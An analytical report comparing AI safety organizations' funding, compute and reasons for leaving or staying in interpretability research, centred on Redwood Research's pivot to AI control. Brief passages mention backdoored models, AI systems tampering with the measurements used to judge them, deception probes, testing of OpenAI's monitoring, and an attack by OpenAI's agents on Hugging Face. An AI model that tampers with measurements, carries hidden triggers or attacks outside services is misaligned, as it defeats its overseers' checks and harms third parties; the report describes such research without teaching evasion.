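Open Philanthropy's grants make up most of the sourced funding for the nonprofits. In August 2022 it gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, and in 2023 it added $5.3 million. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists another $1.1 million for Redwood's collaborations with outside researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records $1,535,480 to start Apollo and, later, $2,178,700 for general support. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2,642,273 for interpretability research under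 Nora Belrose.

Timaeus started with $142,000 through Manifund, a website for charitable funding, and received $1,557,000 for operating expenses in January 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Transluce wanted to raise $11 million in one year, including $2 million through Manifund. In its appeal, Transluce put earned revenue at about 20% of its funding.

Goodfire's money came from investors. It raised $7 million in August 2024. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported a second round, of $50 million, less than a year after the company began. A third round in February 2026 raised $150 million.

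| Organization | Disclosed funding | Disclosed compute | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | $17.1 million in three grants; size of its 2021 grant unsourced | Unsourced | Nonprofit working on AI control, deception and advice to developers |
| Conjecture | $245,000 for a training programme; investment unsourced | Unsourced | Unsourced |
| Apollo | $3.7 million in two grants; size of its 2026 seed round unsourced | Unsourced | Public benefit corporation working on evaluations, governance and monitoring tools |
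| Timaeus | $1.7 million | Unsourced | Unsourced after January 2025 |
| EleutherAI | $2.6 million for interpretability; other funding unsourced | Unsourced | Unsourced |
| FAR.AI | $100,000 for one interpretability project; other funding unsourced | Unsourced | Unsourced |
| Transluce | Target of $11 million; amount raised unsourced | A planned tenfold increase; starting level unsourced | Nonprofit and evaluation partner of OpenAI |
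| Decode Research | Unsourced | Unsourced | Unsourced |
| Goodfire | $207 million | Usage limits for customers; total unsourced | Company and evaluation partner of OpenAI |

Redwood, which left interpretability, has the largest documented funding of the nonprofits. Its three grants come to about ten times Timaeus's total. This looks more like the reversed version of the invented example, in which well-resourced organizations tend to leave, than the original, in which they tend to stay. If more money also improves an organization's results, this pattern would make leaving look better than it was. The evidence for the pattern is slight because this report has no source for the total funding of FAR.AI, Conjecture or Decode Research.

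Which group has more disclosed funding depends on whether the comparison includes one company, Goodfire. Without it, the candidate stayers have about $4.4 million and the leavers about $21 million. Including it raises the stayers' total to about $211 million, ten times as much as the leavers have.

The totals also don't show when the money arrived or how long it had to last. Redwood's 2022 grant averaged almost $600,000 a month, whereas EleutherAI's four-year grant averages about $55,000. Apollo and Timaeus are the closest pair in age, but Apollo started with nearly eleven times as much funding. Timaeus's January 2025 grants slightly exceeded Apollo's June 2023 grant but came 19 months later. Apollo had used that time to build on what it called "an unusually large team", while Timaeus had launched with a core team of three.

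### Compute

The hardware needed for interpretability research depends heavily on the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, GPT-2 small takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte and runs on a laptop. Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes for its weights alone, which is more than many data-centre chips can hold, so a researcher must usually split it across several.

Storage becomes a problem when researchers train a sparse autoencoder, because they need activations from a great deal of text. Llama 3.3 70B represents each token, a word or part of a word, as 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, one token takes about 16 kilobytes per layer. A billion tokens would take about 16 terabytes for one layer and 1.3 petabytes for all 80. Researchers can avoid storing everything by using activations as the model produces them, but then they must rerun the model for each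 new experiment.

Contrary Research concludes that computing power was Goodfire's main constraint, even after the company had raised $57 million. It reports that in August 2025 Goodfire charged $0.35 per million tokens to use its hosted tool, Ember, with a small Llama model and $1.90 with the 70-billion-parameter one. At the higher price, a billion tokens would cost only $1,900, but Goodfire limited each customer organization to 50,000 tokens a minute, so processing them would take about two weeks. For its more demanding functions, Goodfire allowed 30 requests a minute.

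Shared facilities reduce these costs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on its own machines. Researchers send it an experiment over the internet, such as an instruction to alter certain activations in one layer, and receive the result, so a small group can study a model it couldn't afford to host. The facility can't offer this for models whose developers keep the weights private, and its users share a limited number of machines. It wasn't available in time for Redwood's 2022 study.

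Facilities like this are one reason funding is only a rough proxy for compute. Another is that funders sometimes pay for compute separately. Open Philanthropy lists a $2,587,634 grant to the University of California, Berkeley, for computing resources in AI safety research, which is more than Timaeus's total disclosed funding. Researchers who use such a grant may belong to organizations whose own accounts show no spending on hardware. Funding can also overstate compute, because general support pays for salaries and rent too. Redwood, for instance, used part of its early funding to run an office it shared with other safety groups.

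An organization's plans also affect how much compute it needs. Timaeus could start with small systems because it first had to show that the changes it was looking for existed. Apollo wrote at its launch that it lacked engineers and hands-on researchers, and that it could manage more people if it had the money to hire them. Extra funding in 2023 might therefore have gone to salaries rather than compute. Transluce planned to spend 60% of its budget on expanding existing research, including new engineers, an infrastructure team and ten times as much compute. These figures are not enough to rank the organizations by the computing power they had when they chose their agendas.

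### Goodfire as a control for nonprofits

Goodfire's $150 million round was nearly 100 times the size of Timaeus's operating grants. The round valued the whole company at $1.25 billion, which is not money Goodfire can spend. That valuation was more than six times the $200 million valuation from ten months earlier.

If Redwood had stayed in interpretability as a nonprofit, it could not have sold shares on such terms. In December 2023, before Goodfire existed, Ho argued that a for-profit might grow much faster than a nonprofit and would draw on "a different pool of resources". The argument may well be right, but it implies that Goodfire's growth is partly a result of its legal form.

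Goodfire also has reasons to keep doing interpretability that don't apply to a safety nonprofit. Much of its publicity is about science. Goodfire reports that studying the internals of a biological model led it to a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and it works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organization. These projects could support the company for years, but a nonprofit whose donors care about detecting deception would have to justify the same research with a different result.

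An interpretability company that left the field would be giving up the product its investors had funded. Grantmakers usually review a nonprofit every year or two and may welcome a change of plan. Companies and nonprofits therefore face different penalties for leaving, even when their research is going equally well.

Goodfire has since turned down, or at least failed to agree on, a much larger sum. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, that a senior OpenAI manager had proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. Instead of a sale, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and look for unexpected behaviour as models train. This safety work is better evidence of practical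 demand than the scientific work, but OpenAI has only just begun the programme.

Stayers and leavers don't divide by legal form. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally bound to weigh a stated public purpose, because it expected demand that a nonprofit would struggle to meet. Juniper Ventures invested in both Apollo and Goodfire's latest round. Goodfire now has more in common with Apollo, a leaver, than with Timaeus in terms of capital and commercial pressure.

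The organizations also affect one another's results. Apollo was an early partner for Ember, and both Redwood and Apollo have used Docent, Transluce's tool for analyzing the behaviour of AI agents. So these two organizations, which pivoted, have worked with tools built by the supposed control group, which stayed. If those tools helped them, comparing the two groups understates the tools' value.

### How the grouping depends on definitions

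The strictest comparison would include only nonprofits that began in interpretability and had to decide whether to stay. Redwood is then the only clear leaver, since Conjecture was never a nonprofit and Apollo no longer is one. Apollo is still hard to classify, because the new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit, which keeps its remaining funds to spend on its mission. Apollo's recorded outcome would therefore depend on whether an observer follows the legal entity or the name.

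A looser definition includes groups that took up interpretability later, such as EleutherAI, or that run it as one programme among several, such as FAR.AI. This adds cases to the comparison, but these groups could expand or reduce their interpretability work without becoming a different kind of organisation. When Redwood left interpretability, it gave up a main agenda, whereas FAR.AI could close an entire interpretability team and continue most of its work.

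Apollo and Transluce are the hardest to classify. In a 2023 summary, Open Philanthropy described Apollo's first work as focused on interpretability, which supports classifying Apollo as a nonprofit that left the field. But when Hobbhahn announced Apollo, he called it an "AI evals research organization" and split its agenda between interpretability and tests of behaviour. By that description, Apollo narrowed its existing agenda to behavioural tests.

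Transluce has moved towards evaluation without giving up interpretability. MIT News, summarizing an article in *Wired*, called it a "nonprofit interpretability startup". In its appeal, Transluce mentions new ways of reading a model's activations, but gives more space to evaluating behaviour, and says that more than 25 organizations have used Docent. Observers might classify it as an interpretability group or an evaluator, depending on whether they look at its published methods or at what its users want.

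OpenAI's evaluation programme illustrates how these labels can affect a comparison. In November 2026, IT之家 reported that the first four partners were Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If an observer treats selection for the programme as a sign of success and excludes Goodfire because it is a company, the usual grouping gives one success among five stayers (Transluce) and one among three leavers (Apollo), so the leavers look slightly better.

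If the observer removes Apollo because it was always an evaluation group, the leavers have no successes out of two and the stayers look better. If he removes Transluce instead, the stayers have no successes out of four and the leavers' lead grows. If he removes both, neither group has any successes. Each choice is defensible, and none requires new information about what any organization achieved.

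The measure is narrow. Redwood Research is not among the four, but one of its employees spent three weeks with a METR employee testing OpenAI's internal monitoring systems, and its chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If any inside access to OpenAI counted, two of the three nonprofits that pivoted would be successes.

### Organizations missing from the usual lists

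Grant records from 2023 include interpretability groups that seldom appear in comparisons of this kind. One is Leap Labs, a start-up founded by Jessica Rumbelow. Its launch post set out a plan to build interpretability into the development process of every leading laboratory and to use it for scientific discovery. The grant record *Jessica Rumbelow* (2023) shows $195,000 in seed funding in April 2023 and mentions commercial products that would pay for long-term research.

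Fourteen months after Leap Labs, Goodfire adopted a similar plan with a first round 36 times as large. Leap Labs is a more useful comparison for Goodfire than most of the nonprofits are, because the two shared a strategy but differed in date, money and founders. This report has no source on whether Leap Labs still works on interpretability. If the company has closed or changed course, the usual lists include Goodfire, whose version of the strategy attracted investors, and omit Leap Labs.

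Another is the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Atticus Geiger leads. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group interpretability work* records $737,000 over two years for research, teaching materials and mentoring. Contrary Research also names several young companies, including Tilde, which raised $8 million; Reticular, which studies models of proteins; and Wisent, which had raised no more than £500,000. Tilde would still count as a stayer, but by 2025 it had already shifted towards infrastructure for training interpretability tools, which shows that small companies change direction too.

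None of these records shows that a group has closed. A website that is no longer updated can mean that the group closed, changed its name or has only a few researchers, who are too busy to update it. Even a few closures would matter. In the earlier example of five successful stayers and three unsuccessful leavers, adding two forgotten groups that stayed in interpretability and failed would raise the probability of finding every success among the stayers by chance from 1/56 to 1/12, or about 0.083.

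Grant lists avoid some of this bias because funders compile them when organizations begin, before anyone knows which will last. An observer could trace every recipient of an interpretability grant from 2021 to 2023, including those that no longer exist. This method would still miss groups that never found a funder, and those may be the ones that gave up interpretability soonest.

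## Redwood Research's own account of leaving interpretability

In January 2026, Redwood released a conversation of almost four hours in which Buck Shlegeris, who helped start the organization, and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around December 2021, explain its departure from interpretability. They had recorded it about five months earlier, roughly two and a half years after the main decisions they discuss. They had an AI system edit the transcript for clarity and only spot-checked the result, so its exact wording deserves some caution.

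Redwood's first safety project, in mid-2021, was an attempt to build a classifier that was hard to fool. By the end of that year, its leaders thought the project had gone well, a judgment Shlegeris now considers premature. They made interpretability a second line of research. Researchers at Anthropic had shown them unpublished results, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher they often consulted, thought the plan was reasonable. Shlegeris was also drawn to it because he believed that he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts and that this would be useful in interpretability.

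Shlegeris now regrets that part of the decision most, because the skill mattered less than he expected. He thinks Redwood's real strength is working out which modest measures would help if an AI company were moving fast and its safety staff had few resources. Interpretability had the much more ambitious aim of understanding a model well enough to see whether it was plotting, which left little room for such trade-offs. If he is right, Redwood had a reason to leave that would not apply to a group with different strengths. But he identified this strength after Redwood had found work that went well, and he might have described it differently if that work had failed.

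### A score for explanations

By 2022, researchers had published several explanations of mechanisms inside small models, but each team tested its explanation differently. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a single test for all of them. An explanation of a network implies which of the network's activations are interchangeable, so a researcher can swap those activations and see whether the network still works.

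The write-up illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose a researcher believes that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D outputs yes if either check succeeds. The researcher also believes that part C and the third number don't affect the result.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3. If the explanation is right, the researcher can run the network on the first input, replace A's activation with the one it had on the second, and get much the same output. C's activation can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes a great many of these replacements in the same run:

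1. Pick a random input from the dataset. It supplies the correct answer for this run.
2. Start at the network's output and look at the parts that feed into it. For each part that the explanation treats as important, pick another random input on which, according to the explanation, that part has the same meaning.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds into those parts, and continue backwards to the network's inputs.
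4. Give the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant the activations they have on an unrelated random input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork and measure its loss, a number that shows how wrong a prediction is. Repeat many times and take the average.

The replacements come from real inputs because setting an activation to zero, a common alternative, can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and that alone might lower its performance.

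Redwood tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. A score of 100% meant the patched network did as well as the untouched one, and 0% meant it did as badly as if the correct answers had been shuffled. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%. The full explanation scored 72%. It was more specific, so it allowed more replacements, which came from up to 51 different inputs in one run.

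The other test concerned induction heads, components of a language model that continue repeated text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a passage, they make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". The simplest account of how they do this scored 35%. A revised account, in which the researchers let information flow along additional routes and treated three other components as special cases, scored 86%. Variengien, who had worked on Redwood's study of GPT-2 small, also tested the mechanism that study described. Shlegeris later called the results mediocre.

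Despite these scores, Redwood's researchers expected at the time that causal scrubbing would be a big part of their future interpretability work. They called the parenthesis explanation reasonably but not completely accurate. A few months later, one of them wrote in a comment on the post that the scores were hard to interpret, and that the explanations might be nearly good enough to help make AI safe or so incomplete as to be useless. In a later review of the post, Shlegeris wrote that its core contribution was its negative results, and that these had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within a few months.

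A high percentage can also make an explanation look better than it is. When the parenthesis explanation scored 72%, the altered network's loss was 1.22, worse than the loss of about 0.57 for a program that ignored its input and always gave the same probability. Redwood's researchers replied that the score still meant something, because the altered network remained very confident and its mistakes therefore added heavily to the loss. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a project that Redwood supported, shows that a wrong explanation can also get a full score if the replacements help the network on some inputs and harm it on others, so that the errors cancel out.

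Redwood's leaders therefore couldn't decide from the scores alone whether to leave interpretability. They also had to judge how complete an explanation must be to be useful, and they set a high standard.

### The choice between "is" and "was"

Greenblatt's own research discouraged them too, though he never published most of it. He wanted to know how very small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". He rewrote each model as a sum of terms. The simplest terms captured how individual words affected the prediction, and the others captured increasingly complicated adjustments. He then read a great deal of web text to work out what each term did.

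Greenblatt found many small rules. The model added up evidence from individual words, gave some words more weight if they had a capital letter, subtracted a correction, and then adjusted that correction. He could list many of these rules but found no short way to describe them all. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model.

Researchers often study a behaviour because it looks easy to explain. Greenblatt instead chose the distinction between "is" and "was" because it accounts for a relatively large share of a small model's errors, whether or not it has a neat explanation. He also warns that an experiment can identify a real mechanism while missing most of what produces the behaviour. If researchers strengthen one component and the prediction changes, they have found part of the cause, but dozens of smaller mechanisms may contribute more.

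This is a good argument against judging the field by its tidiest examples, but the study is weak evidence about large models. Greenblatt thinks size mostly doesn't make the problem easier, though it does in some respects, and he accepts that his results may not fully transfer. The work also required heavy computation, and he says he spent too long building software for it. Other researchers can't check how much of the messiness came from the models and how much came from the way he divided them up.

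### From doubt to a different agenda

In December 2022, Redwood was running a training course in mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the research deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became steadily more sceptical. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before the course began. He felt that published papers had given them an exaggerated idea of how much researchers understood, although he allows that they may have read the papers carelessly.

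Redwood's leaders then asked which safety problems required looking inside a model. For most of the problems they considered, the best first project did not involve explanations that a person could understand, and there was often an easier approach. Charbel-Raphaël's guess about why Redwood left interpretability was therefore largely right, though the experiments that made its leaders doubtful are better evidence than their decision to leave.

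Redwood received an 18-month grant from Open Philanthropy in August 2022, so lack of money doesn't explain the change. It kept studying models' internals into the first half of 2023, when it looked for problems on which internals would give an advantage over methods that only observe behaviour. One was backdoor detection, which means catching a model when a hidden trigger sets off behaviour that it doesn't otherwise show. The researchers began with elaborate methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and discovered later than they should have that simple baselines worked better.

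Simple methods also did best in a project on measurement tampering, in which an AI system interferes with the measurements people use to judge it. The models available to Redwood were not very capable, which made the experiments harder. A third idea, training models to be consistent in certain ways, never produced an experiment that excited anyone.

These results are stronger evidence against elaborate methods than against studying internals, because simple methods such as probes also use internals. Shlegeris also thinks Redwood designed the search badly. Redwood looked for settings in which methods based on behaviour alone would be almost certain to fail, and ended up with strange, abstract ones. He now thinks it should have chosen more ordinary problems on which internals seemed likely to help.

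Redwood's next agenda began with a meeting in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, asked what they would do if they had to make powerful AI safe right away. Greenblatt spent months on the question, which led to Redwood's work on AI control. The first control paper came about a year after the first doubts, so the date of Redwood's pivot depends on whether the search in early 2023 counts as interpretability.

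In the recorded conversation, Greenblatt says he has no strong view on what Redwood should have done instead, though "not do interpretability" seems pretty reasonable to him. Shlegeris agrees more firmly and wishes they had spent the time thinking about how AI development would unfold, which he believes would have led them to their later ideas sooner.

This is a judgment about how Redwood used its time. Shlegeris also says that interpretability research may be worth doing for reasons other than its original aim. He remains pessimistic about that aim, and wrote in his review that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy examples. Both men say they wish Redwood had done interpretability work such as copying activations from one prompt into another and reporting what happened. Shlegeris compares this to biologists with the first microscope, who could learn a lot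 just by looking at things.

They had been less dismissive closer to the time. In December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues published a written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, in which Shlegeris also took part. It opens with a sceptic's statement that the research is far from useful and that there is no convincing plan for using it to detect deception, but that it is "a reasonable bet to put some resources in".

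### Who left and who nearly joined

Redwood started its safety research with six or seven staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months, which Shlegeris now calls foolish. A year later it had about 20 people, many of them interns or part-timers. Then its leaders lost confidence in interpretability, and some of the people who were most excited about it left. Shlegeris says this was usually partly because they wanted to leave and partly because he wanted them to. Everyone working on the original classifier project also left, mainly because the project wasn't going well.

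Redwood had four full-time staff when it wrote its first control paper in late 2023. The number later fell to two, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, then rose to 12 by the time they recorded the conversation.

These departures make the organization's opinion look more uniform than it was. If a group of ten is evenly split over an agenda and the five believers leave, the group becomes unanimous although nobody has changed their mind. Redwood's leaders did change theirs, but anyone who asked for Redwood's view when it had two employees would have heard only from people who had given up on interpretability. The departures also made the decision hard to reverse, because Redwood would have had to rebuild a team to return to the subject.

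After finishing the control paper, Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered dissolving Redwood and taking jobs at AI companies, where they thought they could put control into practice. Staff who asked about job security were told they had none, which made people less keen to join.

If Redwood's leaders had closed it soon after leaving interpretability, an observer might now count it as a failed pivot, even though their reason would have been that the new research was promising. Survivorship bias can therefore hide successes as well as failures, so a count of closures among AI safety groups should include the reason for each.

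Two people who didn't join may have mattered as much as those who left. Redwood had talked seriously with Ethan Perez, who went to Anthropic, and Rohin Shah, who stayed at Google DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks either would have made a larger Redwood work far better in 2022 and 2023. He imagines it doing what Redwood eventually did, with other staff doing useful safety research alongside. Greenblatt is less sure, and suspects Shlegeris is picturing Perez with the skills he has now rather than those he had in 2022.

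Greenblatt's objection applies to any estimate of how Redwood would have done if it had stayed in interpretability, because the estimate depends on who would have worked there, and Redwood's hiring could easily have gone differently. With one more experienced research leader, the same agenda might have produced better results, or Redwood might have kept several agendas and never clearly left interpretability.

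### Pessimism as a confounder

Shlegeris thinks temperament also played a part. He says Redwood's researchers had "more negativity in our hearts" than Nanda or Anthropic's interpretability team. When Redwood's researchers missed a goal, they were annoyed and kept talking about it, even if the research had turned out to be useful for something else. He describes Nanda as wanting to write papers that show something good happening, and he considers that attitude constructive.

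Nanda's career suggests that disappointment alone doesn't make people leave. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he described interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a high chance of being moderately important. He had given up much the same hope as Redwood's leaders, yet he was still running an interpretability team.

In the December 2023 debate, people judged the same result differently. Researchers whom Nanda supervised had studied one component of GPT-2 small and could account for 77% of its effect, or 30–40% with a more specific explanation. Nanda cited this as the best current example of explaining a component's whole role. A sceptic replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation, and that useful explanations might have to be almost perfectly reliable.

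Greenblatt argued for this standard, proposing that an explanation of a large model should recover about 99% of its performance. By his rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so it could leave out the abilities that made GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda doubted that anyone needed to explain so much, since the important differences might lie in a few places that researchers could study directly. But he said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he became convinced of the 99% threshold.

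Researchers with strict standards are more likely to abandon interpretability, and they may also publish less of their work on it. Greenblatt, for example, left most of his work on "is" and "was" unpublished. An observer who counted papers could then conclude that Redwood left because it was unproductive, when strict standards plausibly contributed to both the departure and the low output.

Pessimism may also have helped Redwood after it left interpretability. Control research involves planning for misaligned AI, which suits people who expect things to go wrong. The first control paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average, and Shlegeris attributes some of that speed to luck. Even if the project shows that leaving was good for Redwood, a more hopeful group might have gained less from doing the same.

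### How much weight the account can bear

Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe their own choice after it turned out well for them, and their opinions of interpretability have become more negative over time. In 2022, Redwood's researchers expected to keep using causal scrubbing. In the 2023 debate, a sceptic still thought interpretability deserved some resources. In his later review, Shlegeris wished that Redwood had never researched it. He may have learned more by then, or the success of control may have made the earlier work look worse.

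Nobody who left Redwood because they still believed in interpretability takes part in the conversation. Some of them might say that Redwood gave up too soon or managed the research badly, and Greenblatt partly agrees. He says they made many of their mistakes because they weren't very good researchers at the time and had poor instincts about when to drop a project or try a quick version first. This admission makes his account more believable, but it weakens the case against the field, because better researchers might have gotten better results with the same methods.

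Some of the evidence doesn't depend on memory. Redwood published its causal scrubbing scores and described their limits while it was still doing interpretability, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* has since applied different tests to six published explanations. The evidence about the study of "is" and "was" and the backdoor experiments depends much more on what the two men remember. The account is therefore more reliable about what discouraged them than about whether they were right to leave.

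Redwood's account is also evidence against the claim that AI timelines, estimates of how soon very capable AI systems will arrive, were the only reason for the pivots. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they lost confidence mainly because of the low scores, the tangle of small rules and the existence of easier routes, and they add that the work didn't suit them. None of these reasons depends on believing that such systems were close.

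Timelines may still have contributed. December 2022 was just after ChatGPT's release, and the question that led to control was about what to do immediately. Greenblatt also argues that interpretability is unlikely to solve most safety problems at its past rate of progress, especially on the short timelines common at Anthropic. Slow progress is a stronger reason to leave when time is short, so Redwood might have persisted despite the same disappointing results if its leaders had expected to have fifty years.

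## Conjecture's and Apollo Research's accounts of changing course

Redwood's leaders spent hours explaining why they left interpretability. Conjecture and Apollo have said much less, mostly in announcements, progress reports and job adverts. Conjecture's chief executive says in general terms that most of what the company tried didn't work. Apollo was still hopeful about its interpretability research in December 2024, and it doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it later stopped.

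### Conjecture's first year

In his retrospective *Conjecture*, chief executive Leahy (2024) writes that the company began in London with seven people, about two years before February 2024. That puts its founding in early 2022, more than a year earlier than the grant record alone could establish.

Conjecture worked early on sparse autoencoders, which later became central to the field. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from an AI safety training programme, Sharkey studied them as a research engineer at Conjecture as an answer to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey later co-founded Apollo Research, which sought donations in 2023 through *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. One donor, Tristan Hume, commented there that work by Sharkey and Hobbhahn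 had significantly contributed to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

By then Conjecture had already chosen another direction. Leahy dates the first ideas for it to the late summer of 2022, about six months after the company began. Conjecture's interpretability work therefore had little time to succeed or fail before the company began considering an alternative, and the results that made sparse autoencoders popular came later.

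### Cognitive Emulation and the reasons for it

In February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* introduced the company's new main research direction. Conjecture wanted to build AI out of steps that resemble human reasoning, so that its designers could follow what it did and limit what it could do. A chess program, for instance, should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Each component was meant to do a job that people understood, with no hidden side effects, but Conjecture did not aim to copy the brain's neurons.

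Conjecture accepted that such a system would still need some computation that nobody understood, which it called "Magic". The designers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it. Conjecture's proposed test of success was whether these AIs could replace the people in a larger system without drastically changing its behavior. Conjecture hoped to keep the AIs within roughly human abilities, because laws and institutions are designed around those limits.

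This plan and interpretability start from the same problem, but Conjecture wanted to build systems that needed less explaining. Someone might prefer Conjecture's plan because they thought interpretability was hopeless, or because they thought it was promising but too slow. The announcement doesn't make clear which Conjecture believed. In it, Conjecture argued that developers were racing to build systems they didn't understand and that this was intrinsically dangerous. Conjecture also wrote that researchers should learn all they could about alignment from existing systems before anyone built more capable ones, which is not a rejection of studying networks.

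Conjecture withheld most technical details because of the AI race, so outsiders couldn't judge from the announcement whether the new agenda was better than the old one. Leahy said the company itself needed another year of work to be certain of its direction.

Leahy attributes more of the change to results. In his retrospective, he lists interpretability with several other approaches, including "simulators" and "cyborgism", and writes that Conjecture found its new direction "after many months of dead ends". He doesn't identify the dead ends, so interpretability may have been the worst of them, or Conjecture may have dropped a fairly promising line of research because it preferred another.

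The commercial case is clearer in 2024 than at the time of the pivot. Leahy argues that businesses want a system that can carry out ten simple tasks in order, every time, and he mentions Conjecture's first enterprise customers. The 2023 announcement mentions no customers. The founders may already have been considering revenue, but on this evidence, revenue better explains why Conjecture kept to its new agenda than why it chose that agenda.

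Conjecture's leaders also took part in policy debates. Leahy says that in its first two years the company advised politicians and world leaders, appeared on television, hosted an international conference in Japan and influenced global policy. By December 2024 the tone was more combative. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) accused technology companies of hiring lobbyists so they could keep releasing harmful systems, and complained that the industry had killed SB 1047, a California bill. By their description, the bill would have made developers liable when AI caused more than $500 million of damage. The advice to politicians overlapped with the technical work, and neither Leahy nor Alfour presents policy as a reason for giving up interpretability.

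They come closest to judging the field in their roadmap, where they write that the workings of neural networks are "utterly obscure to our current methods of understanding". They compare these workings to the human genome, in which scientists recognize a few mutations with known effects but can't read most of the rest. They wrote this almost two years after the pivot, so it is weak evidence of what they believed when they pivoted.

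Leahy and Alfour also criticize evaluations. They describe a former Oracle employee's account of a database so tangled that engineers had to run millions of tests after changing one line. They argue that even Oracle could test each part of its code separately, while AI developers run evaluations on the whole model and can't predict which result will change next. Apollo moved towards the kind of testing that Leahy and Alfour find inadequate. Counting both organizations as having left interpretability therefore groups Conjecture, which wanted to stop building opaque systems, with Apollo, which tests them.

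### Apollo's plan to combine interpretability with evaluations

In its May 2023 announcement, Apollo Research explained why it had split its agenda between behavioural evaluations and interpretability. It predicted that sufficiently capable models would fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually need to look inside them, but interpretability wasn't yet good enough to use on the most advanced models. Apollo planned to combine the two lines of research later. It intended to expand its interpretability experiments quickly and "fail fast", so that it could either commit more to them or drop them.

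A hiring post from later that year suggests a fairly even balance between interpretability and evaluations. Apollo Research planned to make one to three job offers for interpretability and two to four for evaluations, depending on funding and candidates. Evan Hubinger, who gave Apollo $100,000, wrote that combining the two was close to the agenda he would design for a new organization. He worried that a small group might struggle to get access to the most advanced models. This problem was worse for interpretability, which needs a model's weights.

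In its one-year report, Apollo Research (2024) said its interpretability team had mostly negative results with a method called the Local Interaction Basis. Apollo had tried to build a new framework and an accompanying method in about nine months, and had moved to large models before it was confident about small ones. It had also kept its interpretability research private for six months in case the work helped developers build more capable AI, and losing outside feedback was more harmful than it had expected.

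Under the "fail fast" rule, Apollo could have left interpretability after one method gave disappointing results. Instead, it wrote that it still expected interpretability to be important for detecting deception, and its researchers went on to develop another method.

By the end of 2024, Apollo Research's leaders wanted a larger interpretability team and a wider range of projects. Its *18-month update* (2024) called the leaders "cautiously optimistic" about Sparse Parameter Decomposition, which divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple mechanisms. The encouraging results came from toy models, small networks that researchers design to test a method. The team was also studying whether probes could detect deception.

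Apollo also argued for its own place in the field. It wrote that most interpretability research closely followed the directions that leading AI companies had chosen, and that an outside organization ought to improve and attack the methods independently. Apollo wanted to become that organization and was looking for a large funder. A philanthropic donor had already commissioned it to propose a programme for the whole field, and Sharkey was preparing a review of unsolved problems for that purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared the following month, has at least six Apollo researchers among its authors. The amount of work involved suggests that Apollo had not yet decided to leave the field.

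### Money and fundraising

Apollo's finances were much less secure than its plans required. In 2024 it had, on average, enough money to last nine months at its current rate of spending, and it tried never to fall below six. In the same December report, its leaders said that fundraising still took up a lot of time they would otherwise have spent on research and management. They were looking for long-term commitments of at least a million dollars and hadn't found them.

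In a 2023 appeal, made in its first months, Apollo Research wrote that it had enough money to pay its existing team for roughly a year. The money consisted of about $500,000 from one funding programme, a grant from Open Philanthropy, and less than $200,000 from all other sources combined. Apollo thought it could usefully spend $5–7 million in that time.

A short runway makes ambitious research harder to staff. Apollo told donors that it usually took three months to advertise a job and bring in the new employee, a third of a nine-month runway. It also had to compete with AI companies whose salaries were, by its estimate, two to ten times higher. In May 2024 it reported that some people it had hoped to hire or keep had gone to industry, partly because it could not match the pay they expected or make quick, firm offers.

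These difficulties affected both teams, but the evaluations team could also earn money from AI companies and governments. A new interpretability method that worked only on toy models had no obvious buyer and might need several years of support.

### Apollo without an interpretability team

Apollo published its first paper on decomposing a network's weights in January 2025. Its job advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, online by October of that year, included the line "We are not hiring for interpretability roles". In the advert, Apollo also described a shift of effort towards monitoring AI systems in use. Apollo therefore seems to have dropped, or at least paused, its plans for a larger interpretability team within about ten months of its optimistic report.

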